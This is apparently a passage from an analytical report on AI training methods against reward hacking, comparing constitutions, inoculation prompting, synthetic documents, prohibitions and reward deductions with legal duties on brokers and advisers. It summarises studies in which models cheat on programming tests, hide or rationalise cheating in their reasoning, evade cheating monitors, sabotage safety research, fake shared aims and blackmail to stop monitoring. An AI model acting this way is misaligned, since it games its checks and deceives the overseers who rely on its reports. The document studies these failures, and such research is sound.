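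The constitution still had some effect on the short written tasks, which were unlike anything in the opposing training. On these tasks, the models with a constitution cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that this may explain why a taught character persisted in earlier studies, since the later training in those studies did not reward the opposite behaviour. On this evidence, models follow the reward in the situations it covers, but the written rule still has some influence elsewhere.

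The rule also changed how the models justified what they did. When the models with a constitution gave harmful answers, they first reasoned 92 per cent of the time that their rules did not apply, for instance because a blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for 34 per cent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. People also interpret duties in their own favour. In the harmful-request experiment, a developer could learn from this reasoning that training was teaching the model to break a rule. But after the programming experiment, other AI models monitoring for cheating caught a smaller share of it in the models with a constitution on one of the two test sets.

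Explaining the rules made little difference. One version of the constitution gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from America's interests. All three models learned the harmful conduct, and the two put through the programming training learned to cheat. Better reasons might still make a difference, since the researchers taught each version only once and loyalty to America is an odd basis for honesty.

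The study has other considerable limits. Khursheed and colleagues tested one small model, and they made it possible to cheat on every programming task in the training. A company's training would presumably reward honest work most of the time. A constitution might have more effect on a model's behaviour if the reward conflicted with it in only one task out of a hundred.

### Permitting the shortcut during training

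Inoculation prompting more closely resembles a change of legal duty, because it rewrites the rule and keeps the training reward fixed. A developer who knows that some training tasks reward cheating, but cannot repair them all, can tell the model during training that cheating on them is allowed. The model gets the same reward for the same action, but the action no longer breaks an instruction.

The method addresses a problem that MacDiarmid and colleagues described in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Models they trained on programming tasks that rewarded cheating began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Some sabotaged AI safety research or pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy they tried was a system prompt that called the cheating acceptable. With that prompt, the models still cheated, but the wider misconduct did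 not develop.

A plausible explanation is that the wording changes what the model learns from the reward. Rewarding a shortcut that the instructions forbid reinforces disobedience as well as the shortcut, whereas rewarding one that they allow reinforces only the use of a permitted method.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B, a larger, publicly released model from Meta. They gave the model 103 programming problems with faulty tests, told it about ways to pass the tests without solving the problems, and rewarded every pass. By the end, models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then measured wider misconduct by averaging ten scores, eight from conversations with an automated auditor and two from office scenarios in which the model could frame a colleague or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system.

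Models trained without permission to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Changing the wording did not stop the cheating that training rewarded, but it did affect how the models behaved when misbehaving earned no reward.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would stop cheating once the permission was gone. They trained models to combine numbers to reach a target and to submit the answer as a small program with its own test. A model could earn the full reward by solving the puzzle or by altering the files. The researchers told two Qwen models about the loophole during training, and both exploited it nearly 100 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence about the loophole for the final test, the cheating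 almost disappeared.

This result is striking because only the wording changed, while the reward stayed the same. It also shows how much the good conduct depended on the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to cheat only when the instruction was present, so a user who wrote something similar might bring the cheating back. The training also had a drawback, because a model that relies on the shortcut during training gets less practice at the task. In one of the models, honest success fell early in training and recovered only partly.

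The human parallel would be a legislature that permits a practice because agents will be paid for it anyway, hoping that they will still respect their other duties. None of the studies of brokers, advisers or trustees tested whether this works.

### When permission comes from documents

A developer cannot always control the prompts used in later training, especially if another company does it. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to give the model the permission in advance. They wrote about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. They trained the model on these documents, then ran the usual training on faulty tests.

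The documents appeared to work, since the model described reward hacking favourably, defended that opinion in debates and judged its own cheating less harshly. But after it had learned to cheat, its scores for wider misconduct ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, higher than in any of the five runs with neither documents nor permission. If the nine runs were divided at random into groups of four and five, the chance that the group of four would contain the four highest scores is 1 in 126, or 0.8 per cent. Some of the misconduct was present before the model learned to cheat, which suggests that the documents themselves did some harm.

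Documents could change the model's later behaviour when they did not contradict what it had already learned. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents stating that models which cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it judged actions this way in many more of its answers to ethical questions. The researchers think that ordinary training data already link cheating with bad character, and that their documents were too weak to break that link.

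The Llama model endorsed its new rule but behaved worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected shortcuts in conversation but took them at work. These cases count against relying on what a model says about a rule. Lawmakers have the same problem with surveys of brokers, but they cannot retrain brokers and observe the effect, as researchers can with models.

Training on more documents might succeed. Jose and Stastny tested one model, and note that companies probably use far more text when they train a model on its constitution. The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. Golechha and colleagues, who also tried to reproduce the work of MacDiarmid and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. The exact wording of the permission seems to matter, which may explain some of the disagreement.

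### Forbidding the shortcut or making it pay less

A developer could forbid the shortcut throughout training instead of permitting it, without changing the reward. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four publicly available models on difficult programming problems and rewarded any program that passed a test the models could manipulate. They compared five system prompts that ranged from requesting cheating to prohibiting it. Prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it.

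When cheating was prohibited, the models' written reasoning often left it out or presented it as legitimate. One model could still correctly identify the forbidden methods when the researchers asked about them, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. The problems in this experiment were so hard that the models almost never solved one honestly, and a model that obeyed the prohibition would have received almost no reward.

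Khalifa and colleagues used easier puzzles and compared prohibitions with changes to the reward. Their Qwen model was especially prone to cheating because of its earlier training on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model. Only 1.2 per cent of those solutions involved cheating, yet after further training with a reward for passing the test, the model cheated in over 96 per cent of cases.

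| Measure | Cheating | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Milder prohibition in the prompt | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Stricter prohibition in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Smaller reward for cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
| No cheating in the example solutions | Close to zero | About 78% |

Both prohibitions quickly suppressed cheating, but under the stricter one the model also failed to solve the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues do not explain why. A developer who measured only cheating would have considered the strict rule a success. A regulator who measured only compliance could make the same mistake if advisers met a new duty by giving no useful advice.

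The reward reductions were surprisingly effective for their size. An honest solution earned 1 point, a failure earned nothing, and a cheat earned 1 point minus a deduction of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Because a cheat still earned more than a failure, the expected sanction alone should not have stopped the cheating.

Training works differently because it compares answers with one another. Khalifa and colleagues used a method that takes eight answers to the same puzzle and makes the above-average ones more likely. For example, the eight might include two honest solutions, four cheats and two failures.

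| Deduction for cheating | Score for a cheat | Average of the eight | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.75 | Encouraged |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 | Encouraged, but less than honest work |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Discouraged |

Even the smallest deduction can eventually discourage cheating. Honest solutions gain more than cheats do, so they become more common and raise the average. Once six of the eight answers are honest and two are cheats, the average with a deduction of 0.25 is about 0.94, and a cheat that scores 0.75 falls below it. If the model never solves a puzzle honestly, the average stays low and cheating is still rewarded. This is a reason to doubt that small deductions would have helped with the much harder problems Hu and colleagues used.

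The deductions also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training. Among the same model's answers that passed the visible tests on a standard set of programming problems, the share that cheated fell from 38 to 15 per cent as the deduction increased. Khalifa and colleagues nevertheless recommend removing dishonest examples beforehand where a developer can check them, because that produced the least cheating and the most honest solutions.

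The method depended on catching every cheat. In the puzzle, a model could cheat only by altering a file, which a simple program could detect every time. If a grader missed most cheats, the average deduction per cheat would be much smaller.
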